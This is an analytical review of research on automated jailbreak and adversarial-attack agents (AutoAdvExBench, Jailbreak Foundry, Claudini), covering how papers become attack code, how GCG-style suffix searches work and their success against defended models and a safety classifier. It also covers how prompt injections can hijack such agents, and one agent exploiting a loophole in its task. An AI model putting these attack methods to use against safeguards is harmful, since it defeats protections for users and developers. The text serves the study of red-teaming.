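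The stage counts partly support this. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures came at the forward pass, where an attack paper is little help. The other half came later, when the agent was trying to get useful gradients or turn them into an attack, which attack papers do cover. If many of those 20 defences had published attacks, an attack paper should have helped the agent break a few of them. Bad code can't be the whole explanation unless most of the late failures were on defences that nobody had broken before.

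The papers may also leave out what an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers rarely publish a break of a single defence, because the field doesn't regard one as a contribution. A typical attack paper breaks eight to thirteen defences, which leaves little room for the details of each attack. Tramèr and others argued in 2020 that human attackers learn more from a defence's code than from the defence paper's imperfect description of it. Fang and colleagues' work in 2026 gives better evidence of how much an agent gains from having the authors' code.

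Contamination could also explain why showing the agent the attack paper didn't improve its results. If the model had already absorbed the paper in training, seeing it again would add little. Carlini and colleagues don't consider this possibility, and treat the lack of improvement as a reason not to worry about contamination. The agent's instructions also took it through the standard gradient attacks step by step, so it already had some of the advice an attack paper would have given.

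Of these explanations, getting stuck early has the most evidence. Two experiments could easily have tested it, but the team reports neither. They could have given the agent a working, differentiable version of each defence and compared its success with and without the attack paper. They could also have added attack papers to the teaching versions, where messy code isn't a problem.

The result is therefore weaker evidence about reading in general than it might seem. AutoRedTeamer's attacks were short programs that took in text and returned text, without touching the target's code. An agent can get such a program working from a rough description. An attack on a defended image classifier has to fit a particular piece of software, so a description of the idea provides only a small part of what the agent needs. Earlier work evidently helped the agent that Panfilov and colleagues later built, which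 mostly recombined ideas from existing attack methods. Its attacks outperformed all of the others they were compared with, which numbered more than 30.

### Where the benchmark stands now

The scores above were out of date within months. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported in the July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the teaching versions and 30% of the real defences. Their best ensemble, which combined several agents, broke 87% and 37%. An ensemble presumably gets credit for any defence that one of its members breaks, so the fair comparison for the 37% is the 27% (14 defences) that the earlier models broke between them, not the 21% that one model broke alone.

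Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models. A March 2026 archive of the team's public attack-log page still lists only the models from early 2025. In April 2026, *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still cited the original 75% and 13% as the measure of the gap between exercises and real code. Models have become much better at programming since early 2025, and many of the 2025 failures were programming failures, so current models would probably score well above 37%, though how far above is unknown.

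The closest thing to a successor to AutoAdvExBench is a much easier test. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a medical prediction model, patient data and step-by-step pseudocode for a set of security tests, including FGSM. The agents had 40 turns to write all the code themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs. GPT-4o, which broke five of the 51 real defences in AutoAdvExBench, completed 11 of 18. The agents only had to compute the right security scores for small models, without working out how to defeat an unfamiliar defence. Even an older model could often compute these scores when the instructions spelled out every step, which research papers seldom do.

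## February 2026: turning attack papers into working code in half an hour

Jailbreak Foundry, which Fang and colleagues released in February 2026, takes one jailbreak paper at a time and produces a program that carries out the attack. Because research papers seldom spell out every step of a method, one model writes out the steps in full before another writes any code. The system works from the paper's full text, including the appendices, whereas AutoRedTeamer seems to have worked mostly from abstracts. AutoRedTeamer kept any attack that got past the target often enough, but a Jailbreak Foundry program is supposed to match the success rate that the paper reported.

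### A shared library and three agents

Every attack plugs into a shared library that handles tasks common to most jailbreak experiments, such as sending requests to a model, retrying failed calls and keeping logs. A new attack supplies only its settings and one function that takes a request and returns an altered one. Fang and colleagues call these rules the contract.

For the attacks with usable public code, the library cut the total from 22,714 lines to 9,549, mainly by replacing each project's own test scripts. In a side-by-side check of three attacks, the core logic shrank little, from 938 lines to 810 in one and from 218 to 202 in another, and it stayed at 18 in the third. The team also reports that 82.5% of the code behind an average attack is shared, but that figure is less informative because it counts the library's 2,014 lines again for every attack.

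Three agents, built on models from three different companies, do the work:

1. The planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper and writes a detailed plan. It copies out prompts and templates word for word, lists the steps and default settings, and shows where each one fits in the library. If the paper links to code, the planner downloads that too.
2. The coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) writes the program from the plan and runs it on at least one request until it works without errors.
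3. The auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the program with the plan line by line, without running it. A missing step, a wrong setting or an undocumented change in behaviour sends the program back to the coder.

When the sources conflict, the plan takes priority, followed by the library's contract and then the authors' code, which settles details that the plan leaves open. The paper is not in this ranking. The coder's instructions forbid it to read the paper, and the auditor's instructions tell it not to report a departure from the paper if the program matches the plan. Another passage tells the auditor to check the program against the paper, which contradicts this. If the planner misreads the paper, the other two agents will probably repeat the mistake.

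The team's experiments suggest this is a real weakness. They tested the system on three attacks with a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, as the planner. On GTA, a complicated attack that unfolds over several turns of conversation, the success rate fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner at all, it was 94%, so a bad plan was much worse than no plan, presumably because the coder followed it faithfully. Using Kimi K2.5 as the coder or auditor instead never lowered a success rate by more than 8.4 points.

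Fang and colleagues treat a higher success rate as a better result in these experiments, which isn't the same as a faithful reproduction. For ReNeLLM, another of the three attacks, the full system reached 72.4%, and the rate dropped to 56% without the auditor and 58% without the planner. But the ReNeLLM paper reported 58.9%, so both cut-down versions came closer to it than the full system did.

### The audit loop and the repair pass

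The coder and auditor go back and forth for a limited number of rounds. Fang and colleagues said in a 2026 talk at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, that the system accepts the best program it has if the rounds run out. No attack took more than five rounds and 11 of the 30 took exactly five, so the limit was probably five. Some of those 11 may have been accepted without passing the audit, although a caption in the paper describes the counts as the rounds needed to pass.

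The system then tests the program in the paper's setting, with the same target model, requests and judge where possible. If the success rate is more than 10 points below the published one, a longer-running agent, Claude Code, looks for differences that could explain the gap and patches the program. The system keeps the patch if it does not lower the success rate.

Six attacks went through this repair pass. Five improved, and the group's average shortfall fell from 16.2 points to 7.6. The sixth, ISA, which rewords requests to disguise their intent, stayed 16 points short. According to the repair notes, its core logic already matched the paper's code, so the cause was probably something like message formatting or a default length limit.

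The repair pass corrects only reproductions whose success rates are too low, which pushes the average up. It makes no correction for rates that are too high, although four of the 30 reproductions overshot by more than 10 points. Cutting the shortfall of six attacks by an average of 8.6 points raises the average of all 30 by about 1.7 points, so without the repair pass the average difference would have been about −1.5 points.

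*CIPHER* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system for attacks on image generators, with a more even-handed rule for repairs. The repair step starts when a result is too far above or below the published one, and it keeps a change only if the new result is at least as close as before. It may fix engineering faults, such as a timeout that silently drops test cases, but it may not alter the attack or tune its settings to reach the published number.

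### How close the reproductions came

Let $\Delta_i$ be the success rate of reproduction $i$ minus the rate in its paper. Fang and colleagues report two averages over the 30 attacks:

$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\Delta_i = +0.26 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}|\Delta_i| = 5.7$$

The first figure, which appears in the abstract, is less useful because overshoots and shortfalls cancel out, as they did in Wu and colleagues' reproductions. The second average ignores the direction of each miss, and by that measure a typical reproduction was off by nearly six points. Individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six missed by more than ten.

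The two averages also come from slightly different numbers. In three rows of the results table, the printed difference doesn't match the two rates beside it:

| Attack | Published rate | Reproduced rate | Printed difference | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTS-Attack | 96.2 | 92.0 | −2.2 | −4.2 |
| TrojFill | 97.0 | 87.5 | −6.3 | −9.5 |
| QueryAttack | 82.2 | 84.0 | +1.2 | +1.8 |

If the rates are right, the first average of +0.26 is correct, but the second should be 5.9. If the printed differences are right, the second average of 5.7 is correct, but the first should be +0.41. The paper repeats the −6.3 for TrojFill elsewhere, so the mistake may be in one of the rates. The overall conclusion is the same either way.

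Chance probably explains much of the scatter. Seventeen of the 30 reproduced rates are even whole numbers, which suggests that most tests used about 50 requests. With that many requests, the measured rate for an attack that truly succeeds 85% of the time would have a standard error of about five points, and would miss the true rate by about four points on average even if the code were perfect. Differences of 15 or 20 points are much harder to explain by chance. The largest, +20, is for SATA-MLM, which hides key words and has the model fill them in. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to stronger retries, so their program is an improved version of the attack.

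A matching success rate is also weak evidence that two programs do the same thing. Half of the published rates are above 90%, and a program with some details wrong could still score above 90% against an old and vulnerable model. For three attacks, the team used GPT-4o to judge the answers, while the original researchers used people. The system also leaves a case out of the success rate if a model call that the attack depends on keeps failing, whereas Sheng and colleagues count timeouts and blocked requests as failures in their cross-model comparison.

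Fang and colleagues therefore directly compared the original and reproduced versions of the past-tense attack on three requests, and both succeeded on the same two. They also checked four reproductions by hand against the original code, using eight criteria, and all four passed. One of these was ReNeLLM, whose reproduction had scored 13.5 points higher than its paper reported. They found that the reproduction fixed a setting that the original varied at random, but they found no change to the attack's mechanism, so the higher score remains largely unexplained.

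### How the team chose the 30 attacks

The 30 attacks come from 26 papers, since four papers contributed two variants each. Fang and colleagues considered only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two public sets of harmful requests. They don't report how many papers met that condition, how many they tried, or whether they dropped any that failed.

This matters because the main claim is about fidelity, and a system can look very faithful if the results table omits its failures. The 30 include some poor results, such as ISA, so the team can't have dropped every disappointing one. But a paper that never yielded a working program would have no success rate to put in the table.

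Fang and colleagues state that 82% of runs finished within an hour. No whole number of attacks out of 30 gives 82%, so the timings must cover a different set of runs. The extra runs might be failures or repeats of attacks that worked.

For comparison, Carlini and colleagues got only 46 of 211 defence repositories to run. Jailbreak Foundry's task is easier because it rewrites each attack from scratch. It reads the original code without running it, so outdated software libraries should matter much less.

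### What half an hour includes

Producing a program took 28.2 minutes on average, with a median of 25 and a range of 3 to 96. Planning took about 4 minutes and each audit about 3. Coding took around 20 minutes, mostly because the coder kept running tests. The 28.2 minutes covers getting a program that runs and has been audited, but not the later comparison with the published success rate, so confirming that the program works as well as the paper claims takes longer.

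On a sample of 12 attacks, the system used 3.86 million tokens (words or word fragments) per attack. About 3.24 million of these were cached, meaning the model provider could reuse earlier processing, which usually costs much less.

Wu and colleagues' system needed only about 33,000 tokens per paper because it writes a structured description of the attack instead of a program. But a model then has to turn that description into a new prompt for every test case, which took about 70,000 tokens each time. After about 55 cases, the total passes Jailbreak Foundry's 3.86 million, although Jailbreak Foundry's attacks also use some tokens for each request. The description uses fewer tokens for a single test, but the program may well use fewer for a benchmark with hundreds of requests.

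### What the authors' code adds

Fang and colleagues reproduced five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the authors' code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. In the table, the text-only figures for individual attacks come from subtracting the reported gain from the rate in the main results:

| Attack | Published rate | Paper only | Paper and code |
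|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ABJ | 82% | 82% | 87% |
| SATA-MLM | 68% | 53% | 88% |
| SATA-ELP | 48% | 54% | 64% |
| GTA | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| Reported average | 77.0% | 66.5% | 86.3% |

(The individual gains average 20.8 points, not the 19.8 in the paper, so at least one figure is slightly off.)

Fang and colleagues conclude that code mainly improves fidelity for complicated attacks. Code clearly raised the success rate, but the evidence that it improved fidelity comes almost entirely from GTA. For the other four attacks, the paper-only version seems to have been closer to the published rate. On average, the two versions were about equally far from the published 77.0%, with the paper-only version 10.5 points below it and the version with code 9.3 points above.

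The team picked recent methods, one older one, and those with the largest gains over the results reported in their papers, including both SATA attacks. Five attacks chosen at random would probably have shown a smaller benefit.

A comparison across all 30 attacks is broader but less controlled. The eight reproductions for which no usable code existed scored 4.5 points below their papers on average, and the 22 with code scored 2.0 points above. The 6.4-point difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. The average miss, ignoring direction, was similar in both groups (5.2 points without code and 6.2 with it). The overall average difference of +0.26 points is therefore small partly because the shortfall in the first group offset the slightly high results in the larger one.

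Sheng and colleagues' image attacks are stronger evidence that having the code makes reproductions more faithful. Seven methods with public code missed their published rates by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 6.6 points for four methods without it. Two of the seven had published rates of 100%, which are relatively easy to match. The largest miss, 10.9 points, was for a method that used a specially trained attack model that was never released, so even complete code wouldn't have been enough.

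An agent can often rebuild an attack from a paper's text at close to full strength if the attack is a template or a short procedure. Attacks that depend on retries, output formats and long set-up text are harder to rebuild from the paper alone, because those details tend to be in the code.

The location of the details within the paper matters too. Wu and colleagues built attacks from different parts of the same nine papers and tested them on GPT-4o:

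| Part of the paper | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Excerpts from the beginning, middle and end (24,000 characters) | 60.6% |
| The first 24,000 characters | 33.3% |
| The first suitable paragraph on the method | 35.0% |
| A background paragraph | 32.2% |

A background paragraph presumably contains little about how the attack works, yet the model did as well with one as with the first 24,000 characters. The 32% success rate is therefore a rough estimate of what the model could do with its own knowledge and a hint about the topic. This is close to the control that AutoRedTeamer lacked, and it suggests that reading the right parts of a paper nearly doubled the success rate. But the judge also saw the source text, which may have influenced its scores.

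These results support arguments both for and against releasing attack code. Withholding it would have made little difference for EquaCode or ABJ. For GTA, it would have halved the success rate, but defenders would then have measured 51% for an attack that succeeds every time. Publishing a success rate also helps an agent notice when its reproduction has gone wrong. The reproduction of TRIAL, a multi-turn attack with no public code, was initially more than 10 points below the paper's success rate, but 2 points above it after the repair pass.

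Fang and colleagues released their software under an open licence and acknowledge that it may make known attacks easier to misuse. Sheng and colleagues plan to release their core system, but first they plan to screen the attack programs and either remove the riskiest parts or limit them to verified researchers.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

Having the attacks in one library makes it easy to run them all on the same models. Fang and colleagues tested the 30 attacks on ten target models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge in every test.

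Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most vulnerable model tested, succeeded 78.8% of the time on average, and every attack succeeded at least 50% of the time. The average against OpenAI's later GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but success rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, including TAP, which had succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4o. The most successful attack was a version of JAIL-CON, which mixes two tasks together.

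GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average attack success rate, 9.1%. Half of the attacks never worked on it. Mousetrap, which disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it in steps, succeeded 82% of the time, and RTS-Attack, which embeds the request in a report, succeeded 51% of the time. The other 28 attacks averaged about 5%.

A small or outdated test suite could easily miss this. Ten attacks drawn at random from the 30 would leave out Mousetrap two times in three, and both Mousetrap and RTS-Attack 44% of the time. The 12 attacks from before 2025 include neither, so a tester who stopped adding attacks at the end of 2024 would have concluded that GPT-OSS-120B was safe against nearly everything. The same 12 attacks would have been a better test of GPT-5.1, because they include AIR, an attack from October 2024 that succeeded 78% of the time.

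Some of Fang and colleagues' conclusions about types of attack rest on very few examples. They report that the best way to search for a prompt depends on the target. On GPT-5.1, attacks that try many independent variants averaged 50.9%, while attacks that learn from the target's answers averaged 26.8%. On GPT-4 the order was reversed. But only five attacks use independent variants, and two of them are versions of JAIL-CON, which scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three averaged 23.5%, so the GPT-5.1 result depends on a single paper.

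Comparisons between models are more reliable than comparisons between attacks. Each attack kept the settings from its own paper, including the number of tries, so some attacks used far more tokens per request than others.

Jailbreak Foundry handles only text attacks that work without gradients. An attack that uses the model's internals to search for a string would need a different interface, which someone would have to build by hand because the agents can't change the shared library. The target models are also dated. Later tests suggest that published attacks still work on some newer models and mostly fail on others. Wu and colleagues ran attacks from 30 papers and had success rates of 91% on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 31% on GPT-5.5 and 11% on Claude Opus 4.8. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, ten image attacks succeeded between 50% and 97% of the time on open models, but none succeeded more than 3.5%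 of the time on OpenAI's GPT-image-2.

### Benchmarks that update themselves

To stay current, a benchmark has to find new papers as well as turn them into code. The July 2026 version of the Jailbreak Foundry paper lists automatic intake of papers as future work, but the released software already includes a version of this. According to Fang and colleagues' documentation, a script searches for jailbreak papers from the past 14 days and picks out practical black-box attacks that use only text. It then has the agents code the attacks, tests the resulting programs, and reports the success rates and any failures. The project also has a public leaderboard where researchers can submit their own attacks.

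The team hasn't published results on how well the automatic version works, and it faces a problem that the 30 hand-picked attacks largely avoided. If a new attack scores 0%, the model might be robust or the attack's program might be broken. To find out which, researchers have to run the attack on the original target model, with a judge similar to the original, and compare the result with the published rate. The provider may have withdrawn that model. Scores from different months can't be compared if the set of attacks has changed, so a self-updating benchmark needs fixed, numbered versions, which Fang and colleagues also list as future work.

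### Papers and repositories as untrusted input

An agent that reads whatever researchers post is also open to attack. Fang and colleagues warn that a paper or repository could contain prompt injections aimed at the planner, coder or auditor, and they leave stronger protections to future work.

The design makes it easy for such instructions to pass through the system. The planner copies templates word for word and downloads the repository that the paper links to. The other agents then treat its plan as the highest authority, and the coder runs programs on a machine with access to paid model accounts. The auditor uses the plan as its reference, so it is unlikely to object to a planted instruction that the plan contains. Jailbreak papers are also hard to screen, because even legitimate ones contain text meant to make models ignore their rules.

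An attacker might want to take over the machine or steal the account keys. A researcher might also hide instructions that raise their own attack's score or lower a rival's, since a public leaderboard gives people some reason to do so.

The closest experimental evidence concerns a different kind of agent, one that breaks into computer systems to find weaknesses. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) studied 12 open-source agents of this kind. They assumed the attacker controls only the system the agent is testing and knows nothing about the agent or its operator. They could almost always trick the agents into running hostile code, even when the agents used frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. With 10 of the 12, they could also compromise the operator's machine. Three of those ten had no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what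 a program can reach), and most of the others had one the attacker could escape.

These results don't carry over directly to an agent that reads papers, because a hostile computer system can respond to what the agent does, while the text of a posted paper is fixed. But the trick worked by creating a misleading situation in which running the hostile code looked like a sensible way to finish the task. It needed no planted commands, so a filter that scans papers for suspicious instructions could miss a similar attack.

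Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the system as if the model were already hostile and limiting the damage it can do. For Jailbreak Foundry, that would mean running the coder on an isolated machine, with no access to the operator's files and with account keys that have a low spending limit and are easy to cancel.

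## March to June 2026: agents that rewrite published attack algorithms

Jailbreak Foundry is designed to reproduce published attacks faithfully. Panfilov and colleagues released Claudini in March 2026 and extended it over the following months. Claudini instead starts from working code for 33 published attacks and has an agent write better ones. The team also ran the agent without most of that code, so Claudini gives much more direct evidence than the earlier systems about whether previous work helps an attack agent.

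Claudini's agent writes search algorithms, whereas PAIR's attacker model writes prompts for the target and AutoRedTeamer's agent writes programs that reword a request. Each search algorithm takes a model and a desired output, and looks for a string of text that makes the model produce that output. A prompt may stop working when the developer retrains the model, but an attacker who has the new version's weights can run the search algorithm again to get a new string.

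### How optimisation attacks work

Most of the 33 methods are variations on GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a white-box attack that Zou and others published in 2023. The attacker adds a short run of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of the input and chooses a target output. The target could be the opening words of a compliant answer, since a model that has started to comply usually continues.

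The image attacks in AutoAdvExBench could follow the gradient directly, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. A position in a suffix holds one token or another, with nothing in between. GCG therefore uses the gradient only as a rough guide and checks its suggestions by trial:

1. Start with a suffix of arbitrary tokens.
2. Compute the gradient, which suggests the replacement tokens at each position that might bring the target output closer.
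3. Make several hundred copies of the suffix, each with one token replaced by a promising alternative.
4. Run the model on every copy and keep the best one.
5. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

Of the 33 methods, 21 swap whole tokens in roughly this way. Eight treat each position as a blend of many tokens and adjust the blend gradually before choosing a single token, and four use no gradients. Many of the later papers change one part of the procedure, such as how to choose the candidates or how many tokens to replace at once.

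### What the loss measures

All of these methods try to reduce the token-forcing loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the target output. If the target consists of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and $c(x)$ is the full input with suffix $x$ in place, Panfilov and colleagues define the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\big(t_i \mid c(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\big)$$

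where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each target token after the ones before it. A loss of zero means that the model is certain to produce the target.

The formula is a sum over the target's tokens, but the losses in the paper are almost certainly averages per token. The pseudocode in the appendix takes a mean, and the results only make sense that way. Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the test models, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so assigning them all equal probability would give a loss of $\ln 150{,}000 \approx 11.9$ per token. Several of the weakest published methods have losses of about 12 on Qwen, as expected of failed attacks. If 12 were the total for a ten-token target, these failed attacks would have given each target token a probability of about 30%.

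If the loss is a per-token average, the typical probability per token is $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$. The best published methods, with their default settings, reached a loss close to 3.78 on Qwen, which means about 2% per token. The best loss Claudini's agent reached on Qwen was 0.12, which means about 89% per token. At that loss, a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities has a 30% chance of producing a full ten-token target. The chance is higher if the model always picks its most likely token.

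Panfilov and colleagues report that the agent reached a loss ten times lower than that of the best tuned version of a published method. Loss is measured on a logarithmic scale, so ratios of losses can mislead. Here, the probability per token rose from about 24% to about 87%.

### The autoresearch loop

The set-up comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who released a small project called autoresearch in March 2026. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs the training for a few minutes, checks whether the model predicts text better, and tries another edit. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy wrote that swarms of agents could do the same for any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had used a similar cycle in 2025 to find a new algorithm for multiplying matrices.

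The token-forcing loss is this kind of measure. A program can compute it in moments, without a judge. Claudini's agent begins with the code of the published methods, their scores and a script for testing new ones. It then repeats four steps:

1. It reads its own log, the existing methods and their results.
2. It designs a new method and writes it as a Python program.
3. It submits the program to run on a set of training targets.
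4. It reads the resulting loss and notes what to try next.

Each new method joins the pool that the agent can build on. The cycle restarts automatically, although people could step in if the agent got stuck or started cheating.

Every method gets the same computing budget, counted in arithmetic operations. The team estimates that a forward pass takes two operations per model parameter per token, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes four. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a suffix and target totaling 25 tokens, the budget of $10^{17}$ operations allows roughly 100,000 gradient computations. A method that tests more candidates per step gets fewer steps, so the agent can't get better results just by computing more.

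### Random strings, and a comparison with ordinary tuning

In the main experiment, the agent had to force models to output ten tokens drawn at random, using a suffix of 15 tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a method should succeed only if it searches well. (There is one loophole. A 15-token suffix has room to ask the model to repeat the ten tokens, but only GPT-5.5, one of four models the team tried as the agent, found this.)

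The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, ran 100 experiments. The first 19 were on Qwen-2.5-7B, the next 44 on Llama-2-7B and the rest on Gemma-7B. The team switched to the next model when progress stalled.

For comparison, the team used Optuna, a standard tool that tunes a program's numerical settings by trying values and modelling which ones work. Optuna ran 100 trials on each of 25 published methods, all on Qwen. It had 25 times as many trials as the agent, but it could only adjust one method's settings at a time and could not combine methods. By its sixth experiment, the agent had beaten the best result from all 2,500 Optuna trials. Optuna also overfitted. Its loss on the training targets kept falling after its loss on unseen targets had stopped improving.

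The table shows the average loss on held-out targets for some of the methods. The agent never worked on the last two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

| Attack algorithm | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| I-GCG-LSGM (best published average) | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
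| GCG, tuned by Optuna | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| ADC, tuned by Optuna | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| I-GCG, tuned by Optuna (best tuned average) | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The agent's methods have the lowest averages, but their lead varies by model and is large on Qwen and Llama-3-8B. On Gemma-7B, version 82 is barely ahead of the best tuned method, which scored 2.44. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC with its default settings beats all of the agent's methods. On Llama-2-7B, both of the agent's best versions do slightly worse than the original GCG, even though the agent ran 44 experiments on that model. Panfilov and colleagues write that the agent's methods consistently outperform the existing ones on held-out targets, which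 is true of the averages but not of every model.

The published methods were also at a disadvantage at their default settings. Tuning lowered GCG's average from 4.43 to 3.26, almost level with the best of its untuned successors. Proper tuning of the original method may therefore achieve much of the apparent progress made since 2023. Panfilov and colleagues urge researchers who propose a new attack to compare it with tuned versions of the old ones. They also warn against reading the table as a ranking of the published attacks. Nine of the 33 included parts designed specifically for jailbreaking, and the team removed most of those parts, so a method that does badly on random strings may still be good at jailbreaking.

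Optuna does much better on Karpathy's original task. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave Optuna and several agents 24 hours each to improve the same small language model. The model's starting score was about 0.991, and lower is better. Optuna's standard method reached 0.9768, and Opus 4.6, editing the code freely, reached 0.9770. Both results are averages of three runs, and the runs varied by far more than the 0.0002 difference between the averages.

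The results probably differ because the two tasks offer different opportunities. Karpathy's training program was already well designed, so most of what remained was choosing good numbers, which a tuning tool does well. In Claudini, the agent had 33 separate programs, and the large gains came from joining parts of them. The best system that Ferreira and colleagues tested, which reached 0.9739, was a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 could see a classical tuner's working state and override some of its choices. Panfilov and colleagues didn't try a hybrid, but one would suit their problem well, because an agent could combine the methods and a tuner could set the numbers.

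### From random strings to a defended model

The team then ran the agent's methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. Each attack added a suffix to the untrusted part of the input to make the model output a particular word instead of following the user's instruction. Version 82 succeeded in all 50 held-out cases. The best published method, after tuning with Optuna, succeeded in 41 (82%). If the two methods were equally effective, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

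The agent had developed version 82 without seeing this model or this task, so the result is good evidence that it had found a better search method rather than a trick for random strings. But only the algorithm was carried over. The team still had to run it on Meta-SecAlign, with full access to the model's weights, to find a suffix for each case. This is a much weaker kind of transfer than finding a string on one model and using it against another whose weights are secret.

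A real attacker who plants a prompt injection in an email or a web page would also be limited to text, whereas the search and the final test worked directly on token numbers. Some of the suffixes, once written out as text, would break up into different tokens when the model read them, so the success rate would probably be lower than 100% in practice.

In a separate experiment on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the best agent-written method succeeded in 80% of 40 held-out cases, compared with 47.5% for the best published method.

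### What the library was worth

To find out how much the agent's results depended on earlier work, Panfilov and colleagues ran it again with GCG as the only method in its library. They tested two agents, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, using random targets on Qwen. The table gives the lowest loss on the training targets, with the probability per token in brackets.

| Agent | All 33 methods and their scores | GCG only |
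|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.12 (89%) | 2.12 (12%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 (35%) | 6.03 (0.2%) |

The library made a large difference to both, whereas the AutoRedTeamer and AutoAdvExBench experiments had shown no clear benefit from earlier work. The difference is far larger than the usual variation between methods, although each result in the table appears to come from a single run.

The agents given only GCG could still search the internet for other methods, though nobody told them to. Opus 4.6 found a published method called Probe Sampling and downloaded a small Qwen model that the method needs as a helper. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. Its final loss of 6.03 is about what one would expect from that, since GCG tuned by Optuna scored 5.32 on held-out targets for the same model. The experiment therefore compares a curated library with whatever an agent finds unaided, so it doesn't isolate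 the effect of reading the literature.

The models had probably also seen many of the 33 papers in training, because most came out in 2024 or earlier. If so, the agents with only GCG weren't short of ideas in principle. They lacked working code and scores showing which methods worked best on the task. The run with the full library also started from the strongest published method, while the other started from GCG. Panfilov and colleagues didn't separate these advantages. Giving an agent the 33 papers without the code, or the code without the scores, would have shown which mattered.

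A study of ordinary machine-learning research suggests that the papers alone help much less. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, gave six agents six tasks, such as classifying photographs of birds and forecasting the weather. Each agent did each task once with a prepared collection of papers and their code and once without it, with internet access both times. By a count of the published results, the best score was higher with the collection in 20 of the 36 pairs, lower in 15 and tied in one, which is close to what chance would produce.

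The agents in that study had the researchers' original code and could submit at most ten solutions in 24 hours. Carlini and colleagues found that research code is often hard to get running. Claudini's agent had every method in the same format, already tested on the same task, and could run 100 experiments with them. If that explains the difference, then turning papers into tested programs, which Jailbreak Foundry automates, matters more in literature mining than finding the papers.

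### Four agents

The team also ran the random-target task with Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.1, from Z.ai. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 performed best. GPT-5.5 had a much higher loss than Opus 4.6 with either library, even though it found the trick of asking the model to repeat the target.

This ranking is surprising if it reflects general research ability. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 long tasks that involve improving software or AI models, with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 came third on average scores and second on best scores, ahead of Kimi K2.7-Code, a later relative of K2.6, on both. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 in average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.122 in best scores. This suggests that a weaker model can do very well on a good run, so the order of Claudini's agents,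 which had one run each, may not mean much.

Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 arrived at the same algorithm. The two versions differ in three numerical settings and in whether they add up or average the loss over several parallel searches. The latter difference only rescales one of the settings. Panfilov and colleagues suspect this algorithm is a local optimum, the best result within easy reach of the methods in the library. If they are right, others who give a capable agent the same library may well get the same attack. But the library doesn't always lead to one algorithm. On the safety classifier, two separate runs of Opus 4.6 produced quite different ones.

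The runs were cheap by research standards. Each used five data-centre GPUs and an ordinary subscription. The subscriptions cost $200 for Claude Code, $100 for OpenAI's Codex and $20 for OpenCode, the software that ran Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment with the full library, so 100 experiments would take around 32 hours.

### Where the best method came from

The agent saved every version with its code, so the team could trace what each one took from earlier methods. The first version on random targets merged three published ideas, all from the GCG family. By the sixth version, the agent had switched its base to ADC, one of the methods that blend tokens, and had added LSGM, a gradient adjustment that an earlier paper had used with GCG. This combination beat Optuna, and Kimi K2.6 also found it.

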